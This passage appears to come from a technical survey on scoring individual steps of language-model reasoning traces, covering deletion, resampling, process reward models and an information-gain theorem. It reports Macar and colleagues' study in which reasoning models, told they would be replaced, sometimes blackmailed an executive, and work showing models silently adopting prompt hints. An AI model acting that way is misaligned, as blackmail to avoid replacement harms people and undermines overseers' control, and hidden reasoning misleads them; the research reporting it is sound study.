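Deleting only step 3 or only step 4 has zero influence on the answer, because the model can still read 84 from the other step. If both are deleted, the model has to subtract and halve without writing anything down, and the probability of 42 drops from 93% to 12%. Testing only single deletions would wrongly suggest that the answer never depended on the subtraction.

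AttriCoT's full table contains a hint of what happened. Step 4 becomes much less likely without step 3, so the table would show step 3 influencing step 4 but not the answer. Removing pairs of steps would help more. A linear model fitted to the four rows above divides the credit fairly, giving each step an influence of 1.5 bits. But because the model adds separate effects, it can't represent the fact that either step is enough, and it predicts a log-probability of +0.65 for the complete trace, which would be a probability above 1.

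Wei and colleagues tried a version that adds as many random pairs as there are units. This increased the area under the curves on GSM8K by less than 1%. A trace of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, so 100 random draws have only about a 2% chance of including any particular pair. Choosing pairs of units that contain the same number would be more efficient.

Repetition is common. In the base-16 trace, for example, the model computes 419430 in sentence 32, repeats it in sentence 33, and later works through the whole conversion again.

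### Deletion and resampling compared

Resampling can run into the same problem, because the model may replace a sentence and then write its content further on. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) restart the model from the point where something close to the removed sentence reappears, and repeat this until the content no longer reappears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then compare the original answers only with those from rollouts in which the content never reappeared.

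Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model works as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to replace it, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Four open-weight reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail. For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Ordinary resampling gave all kinds of sentence about the same score. When a sentence's content also had to stay out of the rest of the trace, plans stood out, while statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing those statements took one to four rounds of resampling, fewer than for any other kind. Results from one scenario can't establish what drives blackmail in general, but they show that a single round of resampling can hide which steps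 matter.

A second weakness of deletion is that it leaves text the model would not have written. If step 2 of Julie's problem is deleted, the trace jumps from 24 pages to 120 − 36 without showing where the 36 came from. A later step may become less likely because of this gap rather than the lost information. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that attention masking creates a similar mismatch.

The same concern applies to handwritten edits. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail traces. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

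The pattern was less clear on MATH problems. Handwritten insertions failed to affect the next stretch of text only 9% of the time, compared with 32% for resampled ones. In the blackmail traces, the figures were about 25% for handwritten insertions and 11% for resampled ones. Inserting a corrected product by hand therefore seems a fairly safe test in arithmetic, but a less reliable one when the model is weighing a decision.

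Deletion measures how strongly the later text of one trace relied on a step, while resampling measures how answers vary across the many traces the model might have written. Deleting a step or substituting a corrected value is therefore more useful for finding out why a particular answer was wrong. A developer who wants to know where the model tends to go wrong needs resampling.

| Intervention | What it measures | Main weakness |
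|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | How close the model is to its answer after a step | Misses early decisions |
| Resampling | How answers vary if the model writes something else | Cost; steps the model always writes the same way |
| Repeated resampling | The same, with restatements removed | Higher cost still |
| Deletion or masking | How much the existing text relied on a step | Unnatural input; repeated information |
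| Corrected value | Whether the answer recovers | Needs the right value; the model may overrule it |

For long traces, it makes sense to start with deletion, which takes little compute, and to use resampling only for the few steps where it matters whether the answer depended on them.

### Looking inside the model

If the weights are available, researchers can also measure a step's influence with gradients, which show how much a small change in one quantity would change another. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, computed how sensitive the probabilities of each sentence's tokens were to the internal representation of each earlier sentence. They removed the least influential sentences one by one, and kept a removal only if at least four of five sampled answers were still right and the model might plausibly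 have written the shortened text. The second condition guards against the unnatural text that deletion can produce.

They tested five open-weight reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. They cut each trace at the earliest point from which the model could answer, then removed as many of the remaining steps as they could. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps left after the cut were enough for the model to answer. Removing steps in an order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro left 31% to 43% of them.

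Removing steps in random order worked surprisingly well. It left 22% to 33% of the trace, less than Gemini's order in all ten comparisons and less than the gradient order in one (the OLMo-3 model on the HARP problems). If almost any order of removal leads to a similarly small set, a trace probably contains several sets of steps that would each support the answer. For example, either step 3 or step 4 can be removed from Julie's problem, but not both. Whether the procedure marks a step as important therefore depends partly on the order of removal.

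Nikankin and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations, its internal state as it reads a step, whether the step was removable. The classifiers were right at least 80% of the time, while Gemini, given only the text, was right at most 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The activations at a step can't depend on later steps, so some sign of a step's importance is present before the model has used it. The study kept only traces with correct answers, so it can't show whether the same signal would identify the step that led to a wrong answer.

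Other recent methods also intervene inside the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) changes the model's parameters instead of its text, and scores a step by how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. Zhao and colleagues, whose work on decorative steps was discussed earlier, report a direction in the activations that affects whether the model uses a step. They describe their score as approximate because they test steps greedily and may miss some causal paths.

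### Whether the written steps drive the answer

All this assumes that the written steps are related to how the model reaches its answer, which many researchers doubt. If a prompt contains a hint about the answer, the model often adopts the hint without mentioning it and gives other reasons. Earlier work by Lanham and colleagues suggested that larger models may depend less on their written reasoning than smaller ones. The proportions of decorative steps in Zhao and colleagues' study and of removable steps in Nikankin's also give reason for doubt.

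Some of the disagreement is over the word "faithful", for which Wei and colleagues separate two meanings. A trace can be faithful in that it describes the model's internal computation, or in that its steps contribute to the answer. Cases where a model uses a hint without mentioning it show that traces can fail in the first sense. The steps in those traces may still contribute to the answer, and interventions measure whether they do.

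Macar and colleagues tested this by giving R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They found 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint than without it. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the model the question with the first sentence of that trace, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 completions each time.

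The more of the trace the model had to continue from, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. So the hint influenced the answer through the text of the trace, even though the trace never mentioned it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. They see this as evidence against the view that the trace is made up afterwards to justify a fixed answer, though they accept that the hint makes the model more likely to produce reasons for the hinted answer.

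The experiment is fairly convincing evidence against the claim that written steps never matter. But the researchers selected questions on which the hint worked and used one mid-sized model. They note that such hints generally leave the model's response unchanged more than 80% of the time.

The result also matters for diagnosis, because if a bias is spread over dozens of sentences, no single step contains the error, and a method that has to name one will choose more or less arbitrarily. The cause may also lie outside the trace. An evaluator who suspects something in the prompt should remove it and run the question again before attributing the error to a step.

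The objection is strongest when a step turns out to have no influence. The model may have worked out the same result internally, found it elsewhere in the trace, or answered from memory. Editing the text to remove every copy of the result can rule out that the model found it elsewhere, but it can't show whether the model worked it out internally or remembered the answer.

### An influential step can be wrong and a correct one idle

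None of these scores measures correctness. The false product 153770 would very likely score high, and step 4 in Julie's problem is true even though deleting it changes nothing.

A wrong step can even lead to a right answer. In the base-16 trace, the conflict between the mistaken figure of 20 bits and the figure of 19 prompted a second check of the arithmetic, which confirmed 19. A method that rewarded or punished steps by influence alone could not distinguish the mistaken 20 from the plan that corrected it.

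To explain a wrong answer, the evaluator should look for steps that are both incorrect and influential, fix them, and check whether the answer becomes correct. To find out whether a model has learned a sub-task, the evaluator should also count steps that did not influence the answer. If a model writes 12 × 2 = 46 and never uses the result, the error did not affect the answer, but it still counts as a failed multiplication.

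## Judging steps by how often they lead to a correct answer

An influential step can be right or wrong, so an evaluator also needs to score correctness. Most alternatives to human labels treat a step as good if solutions that continue from it tend to reach the correct final answer.

### Labels from people

The best-known set of human labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, usually coded as +1, 0 and −1.

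A neutral step, labelled 0, had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and every other step was negative. The labels therefore mix correctness with progress, and a 0 means that a step is correct but makes no progress, not that it is half right. In the solution to Julie's problem that states twice that she has 84 pages left, the second statement would probably get a 0.

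Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers showed them the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. Labellers stopped at the first negative step.

For PRM800K, the team mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong answer but that its best scoring model at the time rated highly. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient for training. Because of the selection, PRM800K is not a random sample of the model's work, and only 14% of its solutions end correctly. To find out how often a model fails at addition, an evaluator should label randomly chosen traces instead.

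### Predicting success from an unfinished trace

An outcome reward model can be trained without step labels. Lightman and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem, checked the final answers automatically, and trained a classifier to predict which solutions were right. Every token in a solution had the same target, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

This seems unfair to a good first step in a failed solution. But similar first steps also occur in successful solutions, so the classifier learns roughly how often such a beginning leads to success. Its score at the end of step t is then an estimate of

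Q_t = P(final answer is correct | question, steps 1 to t).

Lightman and colleagues used only the score at the last token, to rank complete solutions. Reading the earlier scores as well costs nothing extra.

This training doesn't identify where a failed solution went wrong, so the model has to infer it. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so labeling the whole solution "wrong" gives little information. Solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning also count as successes.

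### Finishing the solution many times

Rollouts estimate Q_t directly. If K of the N completions sampled after step t reach the gold answer, the estimate is K/N.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this to label steps without human annotators. A second model, the completer, finished each solution eight times from every step. They considered two kinds of label:

- a hard label, which is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise
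- a soft label, which is K/N.

On 160 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, hard labels from four rollouts were 86% accurate with their largest completer. More rollouts made hard labels less accurate because a step is labelled correct if even one rollout succeeds. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of being labelled correct with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. With only four rollouts, though, a correct step from which the completer succeeds 10% of the time has a 66% chance of being labelled wrong. Soft labels avoid this trade-off because more rollouts bring them closer to the true success rate.

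### Training a model on step labels

A process reward model learns from step labels and can then score a new trace in one pass. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the usual training loss as

L = −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)],

where y_t is the label of step t and r_t is the model's score. Minimising this loss pushes the score towards the average label for steps of that kind, so what the score means depends on the labels.

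*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use "process reward model" both for models that predict whether a step is correct and for models that predict eventual success. In the 3x + 2y example, step 3 adds correctly but uses a wrong product. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a step by whether it is valid given the steps before it, so a model trained this way should give step 3 a high score. A model trained on rollouts should give it a low score because the total is already wrong.

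Wang and colleagues give an example where scoring steps helped. On a Hungarian exam question, an outcome reward model gave a wrong solution 0.84 and a correct one 0.73. The process reward model's score for the wrong solution dropped from 0.99 to 0.53 at the step with the miscalculated sum of a sequence.

The four methods have very different costs.

| Method | Cost before use | Cost of scoring a new trace |
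|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Instructions, training and screening | Someone has to read every step |
| Outcome reward model | Many sampled solutions with gold answers, and a training run | One pass |
| Rollouts | None | 80 completions for a ten-step trace, at eight per step |
| Process reward model | Step labels and a training run | One pass, or more if the model reasons before its verdict |

Labels for the last method can take a long time to produce, even without human annotators. For the *STEPWISER* judges, Xiong and colleagues ran 16 rollouts per step on solutions to a set of 40,000 problems. With their 7-billion-parameter model, this took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors.

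### Scoring the change across a step

The success rate after a step, its level, depends on everything that came before. In the 3x + 2y example, the level is likely to be low after steps 2 and 3, although neither contains a new mistake. The change across a step is

Δ_t = Q_t − Q_{t−1}.

The change in success rate would be negative at step 1 and probably close to zero afterwards. The changes add up to the final outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) minus the success rate at the start. If a model solves a question 60% of the time, the changes in a failed trace sum to −0.6, and the evaluator can see which steps account for the loss.

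Xiong and colleagues compared three ways of turning success rates into labels. The first uses only the success rate after a step, and labels the step good if any rollout succeeds, as in *Math-Shepherd*. They object that this gives the same label to a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The second labels a step good if the ratio of the success rate after the step to the rate before it, Q_t / Q_{t−1}, exceeds a threshold. The third uses both the success rate after the step and a measure of how much the rate changed.

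The rules can be lenient in practice. Xiong and colleagues mention a threshold of 0.8 for the ratio, so a step that lowers the rate of correct answers from 60% to 55% would still count as good, because its ratio is 0.92. That seems sensible, since 16 rollouts can't reliably detect a fall of five points.

The results favour scoring change only for 7-billion-parameter judges that reasoned before their verdict and learned by reinforcement learning. Their ProcessBench score was 53.8 with the level rule, 60.5 with the ratio rule and 61.9 with the combined rule. For 1.5-billion-parameter judges, scores under the three rules were within 1.5 points of each other. When the 7-billion-parameter models were trained as simple classifiers, the ratio rule did worse than the level rule.

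A ratio is also undefined if the earlier success rate is zero. In that case, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels a step good if its own success rate is at least 0.5. A manual check of 450 step labels corrected 46 of them, or about 10%.

Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, score the change for agents that search for information, where a step is a piece of reasoning together with a tool call, such as a web search. Their score is

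g_t = (m_t − m_{t−1}) × M/2,

where m_t is the share of M rollouts that succeed after step t. With eight rollouts, going from two successes to six gives a score of 2. They call this information gain, but it is a change in success rate rather than in the log-probability of the gold answer, which is what Ton and colleagues mean by the term.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict these scores. Using it to choose among possible next steps raised the average accuracy of three agents by 3.9 to 9.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the scores help an agent choose its next step, but it doesn't show that scoring a step by the change in success rate is better than scoring it by the success rate after the step. All the candidates at a given point share the same earlier success rate, so the true values of either measure would rank them identically. The choice of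 measure matters when comparing steps at different points in a trace, which diagnosis requires.

### How much a small drop means

Suppose a model reaches the gold answer in six of ten rollouts that start just before a step, and in four of ten that start just after it. The success rate seems to have fallen by 0.2.

The standard error of a success rate, the typical size of its sampling error, is √(Q(1 − Q)/N). With a true rate Q of one half and N = 10 rollouts, this is about 0.16. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of √(0.16² + 0.16²), or about 0.22, so the apparent drop of 0.2 is smaller than one standard error. If the step left the true rate at one half, a drop at least this large would still occur 25% of the time.

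Even a drop of 0.4 or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A ten-step trace whose true rate stayed near one half would produce about 0.6 false alarms of that size on average. Sixteen rollouts reduce the standard error of the difference only to 0.18. The evaluator would need 200 rollouts on each side of the step for a drop of 0.1 to equal two standard errors.

The formula is misleading when no rollouts succeed, because it gives a standard error of zero. A completer with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten rollouts about 5% of the time, so a hard label of 0 overstates the evidence that ten failures provide against a step.

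Some training methods allow for this noise. Lee and colleagues train their model to prefer the better of two steps, giving less weight to pairs with similar scores. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the process reward model also predict how reliable its own score is.

A standard process reward model trained on soft labels treats 8 successes in 16 rollouts as a success rate of exactly 0.5. Li and colleagues instead treat the result as a count from an unknown success rate. For each step, their model predicts a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate between 0 and 1 is. The distribution has a mean μ, which serves as the ordinary score, and a concentration c, which determines how narrow it is. Its standard deviation is

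σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(c + 1)).

If two steps both have a mean of 0.7, the one with a concentration of 4 has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the one with a concentration of 40 has a standard deviation of 0.07. A standard model would give both steps the same score, although the second score is more reliable.

The training maximises the probability of the observed count,

P(K | N) = C(N, K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β),

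where α = μc, β = (1 − μ)c, C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K rollouts out of N, and B is the beta function. A narrow distribution in the wrong place makes the observed count very improbable, so the model pays heavily for false confidence. A further penalty discourages high concentration when the mean is far from K/N.

Li and colleagues tested this on problems with images, using training data with 16 rollouts per step. When choosing one answer from 16, their model was more accurate than a standard process reward model by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the base model. It also used a different selection rule, which penalised uncertain steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better scores. In a separate test, using the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling reduced token use by 17% to 34%.

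The method hardly changed how well the models found incorrect steps, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.2. This isn't surprising, because even a more reliable estimate of how often a step leads to a correct answer doesn't measure whether the step itself is correct.

### Why success is not the same as correctness

The most important revision of the 2023 methods came from the Qwen team at Alibaba. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that rollouts measure how likely a solution is to reach the correct answer from the current step, whereas a process reward model should judge the step itself. They trained models on three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench.

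| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Another language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Training on rollouts gave the best result on easy problems and by far the worst on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on rollouts flagged 46% of the fully correct solutions as containing an error, compared with 14% for the model trained on human labels. One likely reason is that completers often fail on hard problems even when every step so far is right.

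The order changed when the models had to choose the best of eight answers. Rollout labels gave an average accuracy of 65.9%, and human labels gave 64.9%. Taking the most common answer did better than either, at 66.2%. A score that is useful for choosing answers may therefore be poor at locating errors.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, but training on that subset worked about as well as training on everything the judge had labelled.

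Labels from language-model judges can also be unreliable. *PRO-Step* reports that its researchers agreed with the labelling model on 84% of the steps in 50 traces. In a separate audit, a stronger model's agreement with the labels on reasoning steps was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.12), although these steps made up only 10% of the audit. The final answer can also affect the labels. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate steps as good, neutral or bad, but counted a neutral step as correct only if the solution reached the right answer.

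Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared rollout labels with human ones. They found that rollout labels sometimes place the first error too early, because the completer fails from a correct step, and sometimes place it too late or miss it, because the completer repairs a mistake. The early placements mostly came from questions the completer rarely solved. For their stronger completer, the late placements were concentrated on questions it usually solved.

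Their correction divides the success rate after a step by the completer's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. A rate of 0.3 becomes 0.75 if the completer solves the question 40% of the time, but 0.33 if it solves it 90% of the time. They also use soft labels for the last few steps before the apparent error, since the true error often comes slightly earlier. They report that their training method raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1. The correction still can't distinguish a correct step from a wrong one that the completer always repairs.

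### Whose rollouts to use

A model that writes 12 × 2 = 46 may check its work and change the result to 24. If most rollouts do this, the wrong step gets a high success rate. Rollouts can also reach the right answer through wrong steps or from memory. Wang and colleagues found that completers produced better labels if their training data included the questions, and inferred that completers should learn the questions in advance. This is risky for diagnosis because a model that has memorized the answer may reach it from almost any step.

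A stronger completer can hide a sub-task that the tested model hasn't learned. If the tested model can't multiply, the completer will do the multiplication for it, so every step before the product looks promising. If the completer also corrects the tested model's wrong product, the whole trace looks sound.

Using the model's own rollouts avoids this problem, but the change in success rate at each step then averages zero. Suppose a model computes 3x correctly 80% of the time and never makes any other mistake. Its success rate is 0.8 before it writes the product, 1 after a correct product and 0 after a wrong one. The change is +0.2 in 80% of traces and −0.8 in the other 20%, which averages exactly zero. The same is true of any step if one model both writes and completes the traces, because the success rate before a step is already the average over everything the model might write next.

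Averaging the change over all multiplications therefore can't show that multiplication is a weakness. Looking only at failed traces is better, since the drop there is always 0.8 in this example. With ten rollouts per estimate, averaging over 100 failed traces also reduces the sampling error to about 0.02.

If the model never computes 3x correctly, its success rate is zero before and after the product, so there is no drop. In other tasks, the drop may come earlier, at a correct step that commits the model to an operation it can't perform. Ton and colleagues found that rollouts and outcome reward models can both identify the wrong step as the error. The change in a model's own success rate is thus more useful for diagnosing operations it sometimes gets right than those it has never learned.

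## The formal test for a sub-task missing from training

The change in a model's own success rate can miss operations that the model never learned, and Ton and colleagues take a different approach to these. They argue that once a model reaches a step it cannot carry out, nothing it writes afterwards should help predict the gold answer. They define what it means for a model to be unable to perform an operation, and derive the claim about prediction from two assumptions.

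### States, tasks and the update rule

González and Nori (2023), in *Beyond Words*, divide a prompt into a query, which is what the user wants computed, and a state, which holds the values used to compute it. If the state is x = 12 and y = 13 and the query is to compute z = x + y, a correct answer produces a new state that also contains z = 25.

Ton and colleagues adapt this to chains of thought. They write X_0 for the information in the question, λ for the task, and Λ for the update rule, which produces the next state:

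X_1 = Λ(X_0, λ).

A state keeps the earlier information and adds the new result. The gold answer Y is the part of the final state that the question asked for.

Most questions need several tasks in a row. The expression λ_1 ∘ λ_2 means λ_1 and then λ_2, although many mathematics books use the opposite order. An update rule is compositionally consistent if

Λ(x_0, λ_1 ∘ λ_2) =ᵈ Λ(Λ(x_0, λ_1), λ_2),

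where =ᵈ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. In other words, doing the two tasks together gives the same results, equally often, as doing λ_1 first and applying λ_2 to what comes out. The definition doesn't demand identical results every time, because a question can have more than one right answer.

### Which tasks a model can build from others

A set of tasks is primitive if every task breaks down into exactly one subset of them, though their order may vary. Ton and colleagues suggest that the basic arithmetic operations could play this role. These operations don't strictly meet the definition, since one can compute 3x by multiplying or by adding x + x + x. The choice of primitive tasks is therefore a modelling decision, like the choice of labels for steps.

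The span of a set of tasks Φ contains everything that one can do by applying those tasks one after another, with repeats allowed:

Span(Φ) = {λ_1 ∘ … ∘ λ_k : every λ_i is in Φ, k ≥ 1}.

A task is unidentifiable in Φ if it lies outside Span(Φ). For diagnosis, Φ is the set of primitive tasks in the model's training data.

The name comes from linear algebra, where the span of some vectors is everything one can build by scaling and adding them. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because a span always contains the opposite of each vector in it, whereas a set of tasks can contain doubling without its opposite, halving.

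Suppose the training data contains addition and doubling but no division. Tripling is in the span, because a model can double a number and add the original. Halving is not, because adding and doubling positive numbers never makes them smaller. If the data also teaches the model to move a decimal point one place to the left, the model can halve 84 by doubling it to 168, doubling again to 336, adding 84 to get 420, and moving the point to get 42. Halving is then in the span even though the data contains no example of it. So an evaluator who finds no examples of an operation in the training data has not shown that the operation is unidentifiable.

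In statistics, "unidentifiable" has an older, different meaning. A statistical model is unidentifiable if two different settings of its parameters predict the same data, so that no amount of that data can separate them. For example, if the data depend on a and b only through a + b, then a = 1 and b = 2 fit as well as a = 2 and b = 1. Ton and colleagues' definition doesn't involve parameters and depends instead on whether one operation can be built from others. More data of the right kind solves the problem in their case, since examples of division would put division in the span.

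### The two assumptions

Assumption 3.1 in the paper is about correct solutions. Take two tasks that share their first k − 1 steps and then diverge, where one path continues with an operation that nobody could compose from the operations on the other. Write X_i for the states on one path and X'_j for those on the other. The assumption is that

X_i ⊥ X'_j | X_{k−1} for all i, j ≥ k.

The symbol ⊥ means independence, and the vertical bar marks what is already known. So anyone who knows the last shared state learns nothing about one path by reading the other. We can call this the divergence assumption.

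Assumption 3.2, the execution assumption, is about the model. Write Γ^M for the primitive tasks in its training data and Λ^M for its own update rule, which may differ from the correct one. The assumption is that Λ^M is compositionally consistent and that, for every starting state x_0 and task λ, there is some task λ̂ in Span(Γ^M) such that

Λ^M(x_0, λ) =ᵈ Λ(x_0, λ̂).

The assumption is that, for any prompt, the model correctly does something it could have learned, though perhaps not what the prompt asked. A model that reads "twice as many" as 12 + 2 satisfies this assumption because it adds correctly. Ton and colleagues consider it much weaker than assuming that a model perfectly performs every task it has learned.

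### The theorem

Let λ_k be the first sub-task in the solution that lies outside Span(Γ^M), and let X_j^M be the model's trace up to and including step j. Theorem 3.3 states that, under both assumptions,

Y ⊥ X_j^M | X_{j−1}^M for all j ≥ k.

Step k and every later step then have an information gain of zero.

Suppose a model's training data contained addition and doubling but nothing from which it could compose division. The problem is to add 12 and 13, double the result, divide by 5 and add 12. Under the execution assumption, the model will replace the division with something else it knows, which in this example is adding 5.

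| Step | Correct result | Model's result | Sub-task in the span? | Gain according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add 12 and 13 | 25 | 25 | Yes | No prediction |
| 2. Double | 50 | 50 | Yes | No prediction |
| 3. Divide by 5 | 10 | 55 | No | Zero |
| 4. Add 12 | 22 | 67 | Yes | Zero |

The 55 doesn't help predict the gold answer of 22, because a reader of the trace already had the 50 it came from. Step 4 doesn't help either, although it adds correctly and addition was in the training data. If most additions in a test set came after a division, addition would appear to be a second missing sub-task. Addition should be tested on questions where it comes before any step the model is suspected of lacking.

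The proof combines the two assumptions in four moves:

1. By the execution assumption, the model's trace matches a correct execution of some task λ̂, which consists only of operations from its training data.
2. The correct solution needs λ_k, which those operations can't produce, so the model's path must leave the correct path at step k or earlier.
3. By the divergence assumption, what the model writes after the split carries no information about the correct path, for a reader who knows the last state the two had in common.
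4. The trace still contains that shared state, and the gold answer comes from the end of the correct path. For a reader of the trace up to step j − 1, step j therefore adds nothing about Y.

### What follows from a zero gain

Under the theorem's assumptions, a missing sub-task implies a zero gain. So if step j has a positive gain, the first unidentifiable sub-task, if there is one, must come after step j. A zero gain doesn't show that a sub-task is missing, because the theorem doesn't establish the converse.

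A step that repeats an earlier result, such as the second statement that Julie has 84 pages left to read, has no gain. A model can also fail at a sub-task it has learned. González and Nori asked GPT-4 for politicians born in Chicago, followed by their birthplaces. It named ten and gave Chicago as the birthplace of each. When they asked for the same ten birthplaces in a separate prompt, it placed four elsewhere. The false birthplaces in the first response would not help predict the true ones, but that sub-task was evidently not missing from the model's training.

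Dead ends are another source of zeros, and reasoning models explore many of them. Ton and colleagues reply that their assumption covers only steps that the solution needs and that no composition of learned tasks can supply. They describe an exploratory detour Z as

X_0 → … → X_t → Z → X_t → X_{t+1} → … → Y.

The detour adds no information about the gold answer given X_t, so its gain should be zero, though the estimate can be negative. The gains become positive again once the model returns to the productive path. This recovery shows that the model had the operations it needed, which agrees with the theorem: a positive gain at a later step implies that no earlier step required an operation missing from training.

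This reply works well for traces that recover. If the gain stays at zero until the end, the model may have lacked an operation, made a slip it never noticed, or stopped before it found a way out of a dead end. Comparing many traces helps distinguish these cases, because a missing operation should cause trouble in every trace that needs it, whereas slips and dead ends should affect only some.

The gain also has to be about the gold answer, because a model can become more certain at every step without getting any closer to that answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers, each starting at 50%. The model's first token always makes it 90% sure of one answer, but half the time that answer is wrong. Its uncertainty falls every time, while the log-probability of the right answer falls by 0.74 bits on average.

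### Information for a perfect reader

The theorem has a deeper problem. A perfect calculator gains no information from any step of the 3x + 2y trace, and if "information" has its exact meaning, it gains none from any step of any trace, including correct steps.

This is because a model writes each step from the text so far and some random sampling, without seeing the gold answer. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves a similar result for models that diagnose misconceptions in school algebra. If a fixed model writes a chain of thought using only the inputs it already has, the trace adds no information about the student's misconception, though new work from the student could.

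The theorem is therefore true but unhelpful for a perfect reader, because known and unknown operations have the same gain. It helps only when applied to usable information, which is the information a limited predictor can extract. But the proof and both assumptions use exact probabilities, and usable information doesn't obey all the same rules. So the theorem is a good reason to try the test, but it doesn't guarantee that the test works. Whether it works depends heavily on the predictor and on how the evaluator trains it to estimate the gain.

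### A wrong step that keeps all the information

For a limited predictor, the divergence assumption is substantial, and counterexamples are easy to find. Suppose a model always writes 3x + 1 when asked for 3x. Every product is wrong, and so is every total that uses one. But a predictor trained on this model's traces can learn to subtract 1 and predict the gold answer about as well as it could from the correct product. The step therefore has a high gain and passes the test.

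This can happen even when tripling is unidentifiable. The Collatz problem, a well-known number puzzle, repeatedly applies the rule "triple and add 1" to odd numbers. A model trained on that rule and no other arithmetic could apply it repeatedly to get 3x + 1, 9x + 4 and so on, but never 3x, so tripling is outside the span. If the model is asked to triple a number and the execution assumption holds, it applies the only rule it has and outputs 3x + 1. That output still contains the missing sub-task's answer, because subtracting 1 gives 3x.

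Less regular errors can also preserve most of the information. In the worked example, the model wrote 153770 instead of 153870. With x drawn from the whole numbers below 100,000, a predictor that can't triple x has up to 16.6 bits of uncertainty about the product. If the predictor accounts for the model's errors changing one digit by one, the written product leaves at most 12 candidates, or 3.6 bits. A predictor that treated the wrong product as correct would do much worse. So the gain at a wrong step depends partly on how well the predictor captures the model's error patterns.

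Ton and colleagues expect a wrong intermediate step to have a gain of zero whether or not the final answer is right. In two of their four experiments, they created the errors themselves, and those errors fit the assumption fairly well. In one, they shuffled lists of numbers or added random amounts to them. In the other, GPT-4 wrote wrong products, such as 46 for 12 × 2, 134 for 40 × 2 and 63 for 24 × 2, which follow no obvious rule that a predictor could undo. Neither experiment tests a constant error, which an evaluator can catch by checking the products directly.

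### Later steps that still help

According to the theorem, every step after the failure is uninformative. This makes sense when each step works on the previous result, as in the division example, but less so when the solution has separate branches.

In the 3x + 2y task, step 2 doesn't use step 1. Let x and y each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and consider a predictor that can't work out either product itself. The total is equally likely to be 0, 2, 3 or 5, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the model can't triple and writes nonsense at step 1, the predictor's uncertainty stays at 2 bits. When the model then writes 2y correctly, only two totals remain possible, so step 2 has a gain of 1 bit. An evaluator who applied the theorem would wrongly conclude from this gain that step 1 was correct.

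Ton and colleagues used this arithmetic task with Llama-3-8B, but most of the model's failures came at the final addition, so the experiment provides little evidence about steps after a failure. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes traces with wrong final answers as mixtures of correct and incorrect steps, and argues that models can still learn from such traces because of the correct steps. This indirectly supports the objection, since a step can be good training material without helping to predict the answer to its own question.

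### Training data as the limit of ability

The execution assumption treats the training data as a hard limit. Ton and colleagues write that it would be "impossible" for a model to carry out instructions involving a primitive task missing from its training data. Whether models are actually limited in this way is an empirical question, and evidence on generalisation beyond training data is directly relevant to it.

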